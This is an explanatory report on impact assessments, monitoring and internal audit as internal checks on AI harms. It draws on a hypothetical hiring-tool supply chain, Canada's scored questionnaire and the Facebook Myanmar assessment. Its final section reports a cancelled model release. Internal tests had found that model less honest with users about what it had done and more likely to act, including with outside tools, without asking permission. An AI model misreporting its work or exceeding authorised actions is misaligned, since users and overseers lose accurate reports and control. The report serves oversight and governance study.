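# Impact assessment, continuous monitoring and internal audit as internal safeguards against AI harms across the supply chain

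## What are the three internal layers, and where do they sit in the AI supply chain?

An AI system can harm people even if its makers never meant it to. It can reject good job applicants because of their age, leak private records or give dangerous medical advice. External oversight by regulators, courts, independent auditors and the press uncovers some of these harms, often after many people have suffered them. An organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can also look for harm itself in three main ways, each of which forms an internal layer of protection.

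An impact assessment is a structured, documented inquiry, normally before release, into whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Continuous monitoring means repeatedly collecting and checking evidence about a system while it is in use. Internal audit is a function independent of management that reports to the board of directors on whether risk management and controls work. A control is any measure for preventing, detecting or correcting a harm, such as a rule against releasing a system without sign-off or an alert that goes off when error rates rise.

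The people who do this work have access that outsiders rarely get. But the organisation they examine also pays them, and its leaders can ignore their findings.

### The supply chain, and an example

Few organisations build an AI system alone. The AI supply chain takes in every organisation whose work goes into a system and its use. "Upstream" means earlier in the chain, towards data, labour and hardware, and "downstream" means later, towards use. The OECD, the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, published voluntary guidance in 2026 on how companies should find and deal with harms from AI. It sorts the companies into three groups according to what they do:

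- **Suppliers of inputs** provide or label data, write code for others to use, or supply money, computing power, cloud services or chips.
- **Companies that design, develop, deploy and operate AI systems** include those that adapt somebody else's model.
- **Users** rely on AI systems in their own operations, products and services. A user may be a bank or a factory with no other connection to the technology industry.

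The OECD notes that the groups overlap. A company that trains a general model is developing AI, but it is also a supplier to its customers, because the OECD lists models as inputs. This guidance excludes the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components because the OECD deals with them separately. The OECD puts "deploying" a system in the middle group, where it includes distributing the system to others. This report instead uses "deployer" to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, which the OECD counts as a user.

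The example used from here on is invented. A contractor pays people to label CVs as strong or weak. A developer (an organisation that trains an AI model) buys the labels and trains a general model partly on them. A vendor (an organisation that builds a product on a model and sells it) turns the model into a tool that scores job applications. An employer buys the tool and screens 20,000 applicants a year with it. Five per cent of them are over 55, or 1,000 people a year, about 19 a week.

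Each party has different information. The contractor knows its labellers, their pay and the instructions they worked from, but not which employers will rely on their judgement. The developer has the training data and can test the model as it likes, but has no contact with job applicants. The vendor knows its own scoring method and, if its contracts allow, can see the tool's scores across all its customers. It cannot look through the developer's training data, and it learns who got the job only if a customer tells it. The employer knows who applied, whom it interviewed and whom it hired, and may also hold the applicants' ages. The tool gives it a score for each applicant, but the employer has very little idea where the score came from.

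Suppose the labellers tended to mark down CVs with early graduation dates. The contractor would have evidence of the cause and the employer, three contracts away, would have evidence of the effect, but no one in the chain would have both.

### What each layer does

Any of the four parties could run all three layers on its own part of the work. The layers differ as follows.

| | Impact assessment | Continuous monitoring | Internal audit |
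|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Normally before release, and again after a major change | Repeatedly, for as long as the system is in use | At intervals, under a plan that the board approves |
| **Who** | The team that builds or buys the system, with legal, compliance or risk staff | The staff who run the system, with compliance or risk staff who review the results | Auditors who are independent of management |
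| **Evidence** | Design documents, test results, the intended use, the views of people the system could affect | Logs, outcomes, complaints, incident reports | Records of the assessment and the monitoring, interviews, the auditors' own tests |
| **Product** | A document that sets out possible harms and the planned controls | Trend figures and alerts | Findings and assurance for the board |

An impact assessment can continue after an AI system is released. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published a guide to such assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. ISO (2025) describes the aim as understanding how AI systems and their "foreseeable applications" may affect individuals, groups or society, and expects organisations to document those effects throughout the system's life. Assessing foreseeable applications means considering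 how people are likely to use a system as well as how the vendor intends it to be used. The vendor may sell its score as an aid to human judgement, but it can foresee that a recruiter with nearly 400 applications a week may read only the top fifty. IEC (2025) lists organisations that develop, provide or use AI as the guide's intended readers, so the vendor and the employer would each write their own assessment.

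Monitoring examines what has already happened. For example, the employer might compare the share of applicants over 55 it invites to interview each month with the share of younger applicants it invites. This can reveal a harm that no assessor thought of, or drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. But the comparison is possible only if the employer has recorded applicants' ages, and someone has to think age worth comparing. The US standards agency, NIST, uses "monitoring" broadly, for everything "from incident monitoring to field studies". It held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 to learn what makes monitoring difficult, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Whatever the method, an alert leads to no change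 until someone escalates it by passing the finding to a person with the authority to change or stop the system.

Impact assessment and monitoring correspond roughly to steps in the OECD's six-step procedure: adopt policies, identify and assess harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate, and help to put things right. Assessment is the second step, monitoring belongs mostly to the fourth, and internal audit has no step of its own.

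Internal auditors mostly examine other people's work and only sometimes the AI system itself. At the employer, an auditor would ask whether anyone assessed the tool before the contract was signed, whether anyone read the monthly comparison, and whether the head of recruitment acted on it. The auditor then provides assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement on whether controls are adequate and working.

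The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a control as an action to manage risk and make it more likely that "established objectives and goals will be achieved". These are the organisation's own objectives, so an unfair rejection counts as a failure if the employer aims to treat applicants fairly, or at least to obey discrimination law, as employers usually do. The definition gives an auditor much less basis for objecting to harms that no law covers and no customer complains of. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) observed that risk teams at big technology companies worried mostly about business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation, and that their internal audit teams often neglected risks from AI to society.

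### Two senses of "internal audit", and some neighbouring terms

Schuett (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit" in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In corporate governance, it means a specific function, usually a team under a chief audit executive, that evaluates the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Elsewhere, including in much of the writing on AI, it means any audit that people inside the organisation carry out. If the vendor's engineers spend a week checking their tool for age bias and write up the results, they have done an internal audit in this broader sense. Their work may be very good, but they report to the managers who want to sell the tool, and nobody has asked them to evaluate how the company manages risk. From here on, "internal audit" means the function unless otherwise stated.

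In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. She proposes sorting such exercises by their scope, which ranges from an open search for possible harms to a single metric, and by their independence from the company. An impact assessment has a broad scope and low independence. Monitoring usually has low independence too, but a much narrower scope. Internal audit fits her scheme awkwardly because the auditors have the privileged access that she associates with self-assessment, yet they answer to someone other than the people they examine.

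A model evaluation tests how a model behaves on chosen tasks. It provides evidence for the three layers but cannot replace any of them, because harm depends on how the model is used. For example, the developer's model could pass a general test for age bias and still undervalue older applicants for this employer's jobs.

Certification can be mistaken for internal audit because an outside body does the checking. That body assesses an organisation's management system against a published standard and issues a certificate if the system meets it. IIA-Australia's *The 3 Lines Model* (2022) classes such a check with management's own work, even when an independent third party performs it, because management commissioned it. On this view, the classification depends on who commissions and controls the work. A certifier that is hired by the vendor's managers and reports to them does not give the vendor's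 board an independent source of information.

An external audit is one whose auditor does not belong to the organisation, though some researchers instead classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett counts it as an external auditor, the contract criterion would make it an internal one, and METR does not regard itself as an auditor at all. Schuett's earlier article gives reasons for wanting both internal and external audits. External auditors are more independent than any employee, but they may lack context, companies may refuse to show them sensitive material, and they typically see a system at only one moment.

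### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model divides up risk work in an organisation and defines where internal audit sits. The IIA published it in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and has revised it several times, most recently on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. The first line is the people who run operations and own the risks that come with them. The second line supports the first with expertise, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit. The board sits above all three lines, and regulators and external auditors outside the organisation can give further assurance.

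Boards need a third line because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell the board what it would like to hear. Schuett describes the remedy as a second reporting line. The chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is running, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust that account. For this to work, auditors need protection from the people they audit, so the IIA wants the board to hire and fire the chief audit executive and to meet with them without managers present.

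People in both the first and second lines carry out impact assessment and monitoring, so the three layers do not match the three lines one to one. At the employer, the recruitment managers who want the tool would draft the impact assessment, and a compliance officer would supply the template and dispute the optimistic parts. The recruiters would watch the monthly figures, and the compliance officer would check that they were watching the right ones. Internal audit is the only layer that coincides with a line, the third. Its members "supervise the supervisors", in Schuett's phrase, by checking the work of the first two lines.

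An organisation with all three layers therefore has only one that is independent of management. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A compliance officer may report to the board, but her advice is still part of how management runs the business. The IIA also says that the lines are roles and need not be separate departments, and that one person may hold first- and second-line roles at once. The numbers imply no sequence, it adds, so an auditor need not wait until monitoring has failed.

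The roles may be hard to separate in practice. Norman Marks, a writer on risk and a long-standing critic of the model, thinks the 2026 wording makes the second line so broad that senior managers and production supervisors would qualify. He ends *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* by asking which board decision the model would change. He overstates how new the wording is, since the previous version also mentioned expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, but his complaint has some force for AI developers. Schuett places research leads and product managers in the first line and the risk, legal and compliance teams in the second. Safety, ethics and policy teams could also do second-line work, but he found that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A developer could therefore employ many people concerned about harm without making anyone responsible for challenging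 a release.

The third line is also not always separate from the second. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals in late 2025. About 72% said that their organisation used the three lines model to divide second-line from third-line roles, but 32% said that their head of internal audit also had some second-line duties, most often running the company-wide risk programme. The IIA permits this with safeguards, but a head of internal audit who helped design the company's impact assessment cannot give the board an independent opinion of it. The survey covered organisations of every kind and only audit and risk professionals answered it, so the 72% does not show how many AI companies follow the model. Wide use also does not show that the model works, and when Schuett looked in 2022 for good studies of whether it reduces risk, he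 found none.

Internal audit, the third layer, is probably the least evenly spread along the supply chain. Any firm can write an assessment or keep a log, but an internal audit function takes money and a board that wants it, and not every organisation is required to have one. In 2022 the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit functions, while the smaller AI research laboratories usually did not. In the hiring example, a large employer might well have internal auditors while the vendor and the contractor have none. Those auditors have full access to the employer's people and records, but their authority comes from the employer's board and gives them no right to see the vendor's files, let alone the contractor's.

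## How is an AI impact assessment carried out?

There is no standard way to assess the impact of an AI system. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that 38 distinct methods existed by 2021. Companies nevertheless follow similar steps. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, draws on discussions with more than 60 companies. These companies typically start an assessment, gather information about the model and system, weigh risks against benefits, and then choose and test controls, though not always in that order. They spoke anonymously about their own practice, so the report may make it look better than it is.

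Three published instruments show how these steps are set out in writing. Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored online questionnaire, before an automated system starts making or supporting decisions about people. The current rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page dated May 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) consists mostly of open questions. Microsoft wrote it for its own teams and still offers it to others on its *Tools and practices* page. The international guide ISO/IEC 42005 covers how to run and document an assessment and has no scoring rule. The employer in the hiring example could use any of the three, including the Canadian questionnaire, which the Secretariat publishes under an open licence.

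### Trigger and screening

An assessment may start because a law requires it, because a company plans a new product or a new use for an old one, or because somebody worries about ethical or business risk. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* requires one for every AI system early in development, typically when the team is defining what the product is for. In Canada, the requirement depends on the type of decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a system as in scope if it makes or supports a decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A scoring tool that helps a department hire people would be in scope even if the department treated the score only as advice.

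Companies also have to decide how much one assessment can cover. Some that Berrick consulted use a single assessment for several comparable uses, but it is unclear when two uses are comparable. The employer could write one assessment for all its vacancies. But if it hires both warehouse staff and accountants, the tool may treat older applicants differently in the two groups, and a single assessment could hide that.

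### Describing the system and the people it affects

The team responsible for the project usually fills in the form. Berrick gives the example of a human resources department that wants to buy an analytics tool. Companies expect this team to consult risk staff, engineers and the vendor. One company sends certain questions directly to its technical and legal staff because the lead team lacks the expertise to answer them.

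The employer's recruitment team would write down what the tool does, how the developer trained the model, what the tool's limits are, and who will use it and where. The team would need the vendor's help with much of this, and many companies told Berrick that they struggle to get such information. The team would also list foreseeable but unintended uses, such as a manager running existing staff through the tool to choose whom to promote.

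Only a few recruiters use the tool, but it could harm any of the 20,000 applicants. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of Canada's questions. A department must state whether some groups will suffer the worst effects, what share of clients the system will cover, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. It must also state whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most. If it did not, it must explain why, but a "no" does not block the project.

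### Severity and likelihood

The team then lists what could go wrong for each group. The companies Berrick studied consider inaccurate outputs, unequal treatment, leaks of data, deliberate misuse and the consequences if the system fails. Many also use the assessment to look for risks to the business, such as the loss of trade secrets. Both kinds of risk may end up on the same list, leaving the team to divide its attention between harms to people, such as an unfair rejection, and threats to the company.

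To rank the list, many organisations use a formula that Berrick calls prominent, in which risk equals the severity of a harm times its likelihood. The product is the expected harm, or the average harm if the same situation arose many times. A 1-in-1,000 chance of harming 1,000 people therefore scores the same as the certainty of harming one person equally badly. Not everyone would accept that, especially for irreversible harms. The formula also requires a severity scale on which 4 is twice as bad as 2. A scale from 1 for "minor" to 5 for "severe" only ranks harms, so multiplying its numbers has no clear meaning.

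The likelihood is harder to estimate. Suppose the tool garbles 2% of uploaded CVs, so that 400 applicants a year have to retype them, at one unit of harm each, or 400 units a year. Suppose also that a leak at the vendor would expose the records of all 20,000 applicants, at 50 units each, or one million units in total. Within weeks, the employer can measure how often the tool garbles CVs, because this happens to about eight applicants a week, but it has to guess how likely a leak is.

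| Guessed chance of a leak in a year | Expected harm from leaks | Compared with garbled CVs (400 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 units | 25 times as large |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 units | 2.5 times as large |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 units | A quarter as large |

The ranking depends on the guess, and experience barely helps to correct the guess. The employer would have a 97% chance of getting through three years without a leak if the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, and a 99.97% chance if it were 1 in 10,000.

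Scoring severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 makes this worse. All three guesses would probably count as "rare" and score 1 for likelihood, so the leak, a harm of one million units, scores 5 × 1 = 5. Garbled CVs, which are only a nuisance, also score 5, with 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood.

Likelihood is hard to judge, as Berrick's companies found, because a system's users change, people find new ways to use it, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. One sensible response is to require controls for any harm above a set severity, however unlikely it seems, and to record likelihood as a range instead of a single number. The Secretariat has moved a little in this direction. In an earlier version of its questionnaire, it asked what a decision's impacts "will likely be", and in the 2025 version it asks what they "may be".

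### Scored and open questions

Canada's questionnaire and Microsoft's template differ most in what happens to the answers.

| | Canada's questionnaire | Microsoft's template | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written for** | Federal departments | Microsoft's own teams | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| **Form** | 106 questions, with points for many answers | Mostly open questions | Guidance on the process and its documentation |
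| **Timing** | At the start of design and again before launch | Early in development | Throughout the system's life |
| **Result** | One of four levels, each with set safeguards | A written account for named reviewers | A written account, with consequences that the organisation chooses |
| **Publication** | Compulsory | Up to the organisation | Up to the organisation |

A completed copy of the *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for GovGPT, a New Zealand government chatbot, shows what open answers look like. The team wrote in ordinary prose that the chatbot would fetch facts from public websites to make its answers more accurate, and that it ran on Microsoft's cloud with a model from OpenAI. A reader can learn a lot from such a description, including things the form's designers did not think to ask about. But the description does not trigger any particular safeguard, so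 a reviewer has to notice a problem and decide what to do about it, and another reviewer might decide differently. The government released this copy under the country's freedom of information law.

A scored questionnaire gives the same result for the same answers, and the score automatically determines which safeguards are required. However, its designers have to decide in advance how much each answer matters, and the people who fill it in affect how much extra work they will have to do. Canada's form also has many open questions, but the written answers aren't scored. If a department ticks a low-risk answer and then writes an explanation that raises concerns, only the ticked answer affects the score.

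### Canada's scoring rule

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the points scored on them make up the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover controls and consultations, termed mitigations. The department deducts 15% from the raw score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), and nothing if it earns fewer. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

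The level determines which safeguards apply. The safeguards in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before the June 2025 amendments. Those amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

| Level | Score | Main safeguards |
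|---|---|---|
| **I**, little or no impact | 0–25% | No expert review, advance notice or special approval |
| **II**, moderate | 26–50% | Review by at least one qualified expert, with published findings; plain-language notice that a system is in use |
| **III**, high | 51–75% | In addition, a human makes the final decision and the department's deputy head approves the system |
| **IV**, very high | 76–100% | Review by at least two experts; approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

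The Secretariat has used the questionnaire on its own planned pilot of a hiring tool, in which software from a company called Knockri would score recorded interviews with about 350 candidates. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot, which used an older version of the form, show the points for each answer. The tool received four points for connecting to other IT systems and three because its algorithm was a trade secret. Its effect on candidates' economic interests added only one point, because the Secretariat chose "little to no impact". It reasoned that the hiring method doesn't change the number of job openings. That is true of the candidates as a group, but a person whom the tool wrongly marks down could still miss out on a job. The Secretariat did plan for staff to review every candidate whatever the score.

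The hiring tool pilot had a raw score of 33. Its mitigation score of 37 was high enough for the deduction, which lowered its total to 28, in Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another system, which helps officials with a claims workload, show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. That mitigation score was too low for any deduction, so the system's total stayed at 30, above the hiring tool's despite its lower raw score.

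Suppose the employer in the example follows Canada's current rules voluntarily. The area totals below are invented but similar in size to those in the pilot.

| Area | Maximum | Employer's score | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 3 | Applicants include groups that often face discrimination |
| System | 17 | 4 | An outside company built the tool |
| Algorithm | 15 | 3 | The scoring method is a trade secret |
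| Decision | 8 | 1 | The decision concerns employment |
| Impact | 52 | 13 | A recruiter decides; effects are brief and reversible; "little to no impact" on economic interests |
| Data | 55 | 18 | The tool uses personal information; outsiders collected the training data |
| **Total** | **169** | **42** | |

Forty-two points is 24.9% of the maximum, so the tool is in Level I. The employer does not have to tell applicants about the tool or ask an expert to review it.

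The compliance officer then objects that the impact on economic interests should be "high", because a job is most people's main source of income. If each step up the scale adds one point, the total rises by two to 44, or 26.0%, and the tool moves to Level II. The employer must now find a qualified expert, publish the findings and put up a notice for applicants. The expert may well ask whether an early graduation date lowers an applicant's score, which nobody had to ask at Level I.

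The recruitment team can still return the tool to Level I by earning 62 mitigation points, since the 15% deduction would cut the score from 44 to 37.4, or 22.1%. Many of these points are for records and procedures, such as an audit trail or a documented process for testing data. These are worth having, but some would do little for an applicant whom the tool underrates because of her age. Controls added after the assessment is complete do not change the level unless the department does a new assessment.

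The scoring also limits how much the severity of harm can raise a system's level. A system that received all 52 points in the impact area and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is only Level II. To reach Level IV, it would need many more points in other areas, such as its data sources and IT connections. The score is a reasonable guide to how complicated a project is, but it can understate the harm a simple system could do.

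Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a control that may not exist. But for risk questions it can understate the risk, because a department that never finds out where the training data came from can score lower than one that finds out and reports it.

Wrong answers have a similar effect. The Secretariat answered that its hiring tool would not use personal information as input, and that answer scored no points. But the input was recordings of candidates, which the Secretariat described as personal information elsewhere on the form. Outsiders can spot the contradiction because Canada requires the assessment to be published, and publication may be as useful as the score.

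### Mitigations and the decision to proceed

Each serious harm on the list needs a control. If the hiring tool marks down applicants with early graduation dates, the employer could ask the vendor to remove dates from the input and then compare scores for older and younger applicants again. The team records the control, the person responsible for it and the test result. It then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

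Companies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by comparing it with their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take. The board sets the appetite in some companies, and the risk team or the general counsel sets it in others. It can also vary by activity. One organisation told Berrick that it would tolerate no cybersecurity risk but was more willing to accept the risks of lending to teenagers. Many companies found it hard to tell whether their controls had reduced a risk far enough, partly because a system may behave differently in use than in tests.

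Companies review high-risk projects in different ways. Several have committees with members from legal, security, privacy and ethics teams. Senior figures, sometimes including the chief executive, may then decide whether a project goes ahead. The risk managers who know the assessment best often cannot stop a project themselves. Berrick found that when they advise that a use is very risky, leaders under commercial pressure may resist and ask them to focus on managing the risk instead. The risk managers then typically look for support elsewhere in the company. Berrick does not report how many projects were stopped because of an assessment, but such pressure makes extra controls more likely than refusal.

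Canada's rules are clearer about who has to sign. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for the assessment, and under the older directive a Level III or IV system also needed approval from someone more senior. A low score therefore also keeps the decision with the officials who want the system. The same could happen at the employer if the head of recruitment both requests the tool and signs the assessment. The compliance officer could then object, but she could not stop the tool unless she could take her objection to someone more senior.

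### When to assess again

The first assessment describes a planned system, and the finished one may differ. Canadian departments therefore complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again just before launch, and publish the second version. After that they must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for a system that handles many cases, operates in fast-changing conditions or falls in Level III or IV. Many of Berrick's companies also repeat their assessments, for instance after a major change to the model or when they use it in a new setting.

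The employer should write its own conditions for reassessment into the first assessment. It might reassess the tool once a year, before using it for a new type of job, and whenever the interview rate for applicants over 55 falls below a stated level. It should also reassess the tool when the vendor changes the underlying model. The employer may not notice such a change, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce it.

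## Which harms do impact assessments foresee, and which do they miss?

The best measure of an impact assessment would be its detection rate, the share of actual harms that it identifies. To calculate this, researchers would need to compare the harms a team listed before release with those that later happened. The experiments described here test whether completing an assessment changes the harms people think of, which is easier to measure.

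### What people think of when they fill in a form

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tried three impact assessment templates on 38 university students in an 80-minute online class. Each team of three or four used Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's template or a questionnaire from the CIO Council, a body of US federal chief information officers. Team members played the roles of machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative. Their imaginary company had built an AI that could hold a realistic video conversation. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product whose users would choose the character they talked to, and the other half as a tool for first-round job interviews.

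Before and after the exercise, each student chose the most urgent concern from seven values, such as fairness and safety. Half chose a different value the second time. Every team used a form, so it is hard to know how much the forms contributed to this change. Talking about a product for an hour might change people's minds without a form. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive.

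The students' specific concerns are better evidence. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the CIO Council's questionnaire, the only one of the three forms with a question about under-18s, became worried about children. The teams assessed the same two products, so the forms probably caused these differences.

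This is encouraging if the form includes the right questions, but otherwise someone has to think of the harm unprompted. One student complained that nothing in Canada's questionnaire had made the team consider accessibility, or which groups the system might harm most. The Canadian government has since added questions about accessibility.

The forms also led some students to raise harms that nobody had listed beforehand, including job losses and other effects on people who would never use the product. More students suggested remedies too, such as a log for tracing the model's failures. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, but this increase does not show that they predicted harms correctly.

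The students were also role-playing, with no experience of hiring and only one paragraph of information about the product. The employer's recruiters would know far more about hiring, but they would also have vacancies to fill and might resent the form.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this sort of resistance at a technology company that the researchers observed for about 22 hours in 2023. The company had templates, training and an active governance team for responsible AI (RAI), but its data scientists mostly ignored them. One skipped the fairness section of a design template, and one team completed its assessment templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage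 had led staff to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so they overlooked privacy and safety in projects that didn't involve race or gender. The study covered only one company, though the researchers had heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere.

They then tried to make the task more engaging. In an experiment, 29 practitioners completed two fairness sections of Microsoft's template for projects of their own. They did the first without help. For the second, they saw two short stories, written by a language model, about harms their system might cause. One group's stories came from a single plain request. The other group's, which the researchers call "sticky stories", came from an eight-step process that paired types of harm with people who are easy to overlook, rewrote the results to make them more surprising, and kept the most severe. In one sticky story, a maintenance system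 learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible elevator and keeps postponing its repairs, until the elevator breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first section, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second section, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Categories of harm found in first section | 1.23 | 0.81 |
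| New categories found in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Total categories | 1.54 | 2.19 |

People given the sticky stories found more than four times as many new categories of harm as people given the plain ones. But they had found fewer categories in the first section, which left them more to add, and their total was only about 40% higher than the other group's. Both groups also worked with a researcher listening, which probably made them more careful than they would be at their desks.

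The plain stories are interesting in their own right because a busy team may well ask a chatbot to draft its list of harms. Nahar and colleagues generated 120 stories of each kind for 15 AI applications and rated them, mostly using a language model. They rated 98% of the plain stories as relevant, but only 35% as surprising and 2% as concrete. For sticky stories, the figures were 89%, 78% and 100%. The practitioners mostly skimmed the plain stories, and one asked to copy a story straight into the form. The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model might write better stories from a single request.

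The sticky stories process favours severe and surprising harms regardless of how likely they are, and a vivid story may make an unlikely harm seem probable. It also starts from a fixed list of harm types, so any type the researchers left out would probably not appear in the stories.

### Why some harms escape

Impact assessments miss some harms because nobody knows what people will use the system for. In the classroom study, students who assessed the general-purpose product found that parts of every form did not fit it. Canada's questionnaire gave them the most trouble because it requires a stated end use. One student thought its designers assumed that the same party creates and applies the model. In the hiring example, one company develops the model and another applies it. The developer cannot list everything its customers will build, so it might test for age bias in general and leave hiring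 to the vendor. The vendor might see that the developer has tested for age bias and not test for it again.

Other harms appear only at scale. Suppose a fault in the hiring tool affects one applicant in 1,000. A trial with 200 CVs would have only an 18% chance of including at least one affected applicant, but the employer would reject or misjudge about 20 applicants a year because of the fault.

Wide use of one tool can also create a harm that no single employer could find in its own figures. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If their judgements are independent, all ten will reject only about one good applicant in ten million. But if they all use the same tool, and it always gives an applicant the same score, all ten will reject one in five. Real employers' judgements are never fully independent, so the true difference would be smaller. Still, each employer's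 impact assessment would show the same error rate in both cases, and only the vendor could see that all ten were rejecting the same people.

Consultation can fail because the people who are easiest to reach are often not the ones at risk. The employer could easily ask its own staff over 55 about the tool, but they all have jobs there, and many were probably hired before the employer bought it. Rejected applicants would know more about the harm, though even they may not know that software scored them.

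Finally, a system can change after sign-off. The vendor may replace the underlying model or, as several of the students foresaw, applicants may learn which words raise their scores. Even without such changes, a system may behave differently in use than in tests, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a model for checking welfare applications.

Assessing later would avoid some of these surprises. Johnson and Heidari point out that some forms include questions about training data and model design that teams often cannot answer at an early stage. But by the time they can, the company may have spent so much on the system that it is reluctant to make large changes. Canada requires one assessment at the start of design and another before launch, which is a sensible compromise as long as the second can still stop the launch.

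### Facebook in Myanmar

Assessors can also miss harms that have already happened. In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's authorities drove the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of Rakhine state, and more than 650,000 fled the country after military-led attacks on their villages. Officials and prominent monks had used Facebook to spread fabricated stories about the Rohingya, along with photographs of dead children they claimed the Rohingya had attacked. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the government had committed genocide, and described how the authorities had used Facebook to make people more receptive to calls for violence.

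Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), an outside consultancy. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) dates the work to May to September 2018. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) states that Facebook commissioned it after UN investigators had found genocide, but the UN report it cites is dated 17 September 2018, about four months after BSR started. On either account, the assessment began after the mass expulsions, so it could not have prevented them.

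The assessment covered Facebook's presence in Myanmar as a whole, including its benefits and risks. BSR reviewed documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted about 60 people on two visits to the country, where it could not reach the refugees who had left Myanmar. BSR's report also drew attention to the upcoming 2020 elections and the possible growth of WhatsApp in Myanmar, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security.

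BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a statement by its product policy manager.

Latonero and Agarwal nevertheless call the assessment a failure, arguing that it did not adequately examine the most serious effects of Facebook's presence and product. In their view, methods developed for industries such as mining and clothing need to be changed to work for algorithmic systems. They want assessors to study the technology and the business model together with the society where the product is used. For Facebook, that would mean asking how its software chose which posts to show people, as well as how quickly its staff removed the worst ones. They also want companies to start assessments early and keep repeating them.

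Others objected to the report's tone. Lawfare said that BSR emphasised Facebook's positive role and somewhat played down its responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne" and disputed press accounts that treated it as an admission of guilt. Facebook paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control, but Facebook may still have influenced which questions BSR set out to answer.

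The assessment left a public record, and Facebook accepted some of its advice. Facebook (2018) agreed that it should publish more data on how it enforced its rules in Myanmar, and reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content there in the third quarter of that year. It had begun publishing such data before the assessment came out, so the disclosures cannot be credited entirely to BSR. The figure is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much harmful content Facebook missed.

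### A release stopped by tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it wasn't reliable enough to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

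These were model evaluations, which start from the model's behaviour. OpenAI's safety overview of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, described tests of whether the model respected security boundaries and stayed within what users had authorised. An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect, and the harms it finds may have little to do with misbehaviour by the model. For example, a perfectly honest and obedient model could still give older applicants lower scores, which tests for deception would not reveal.

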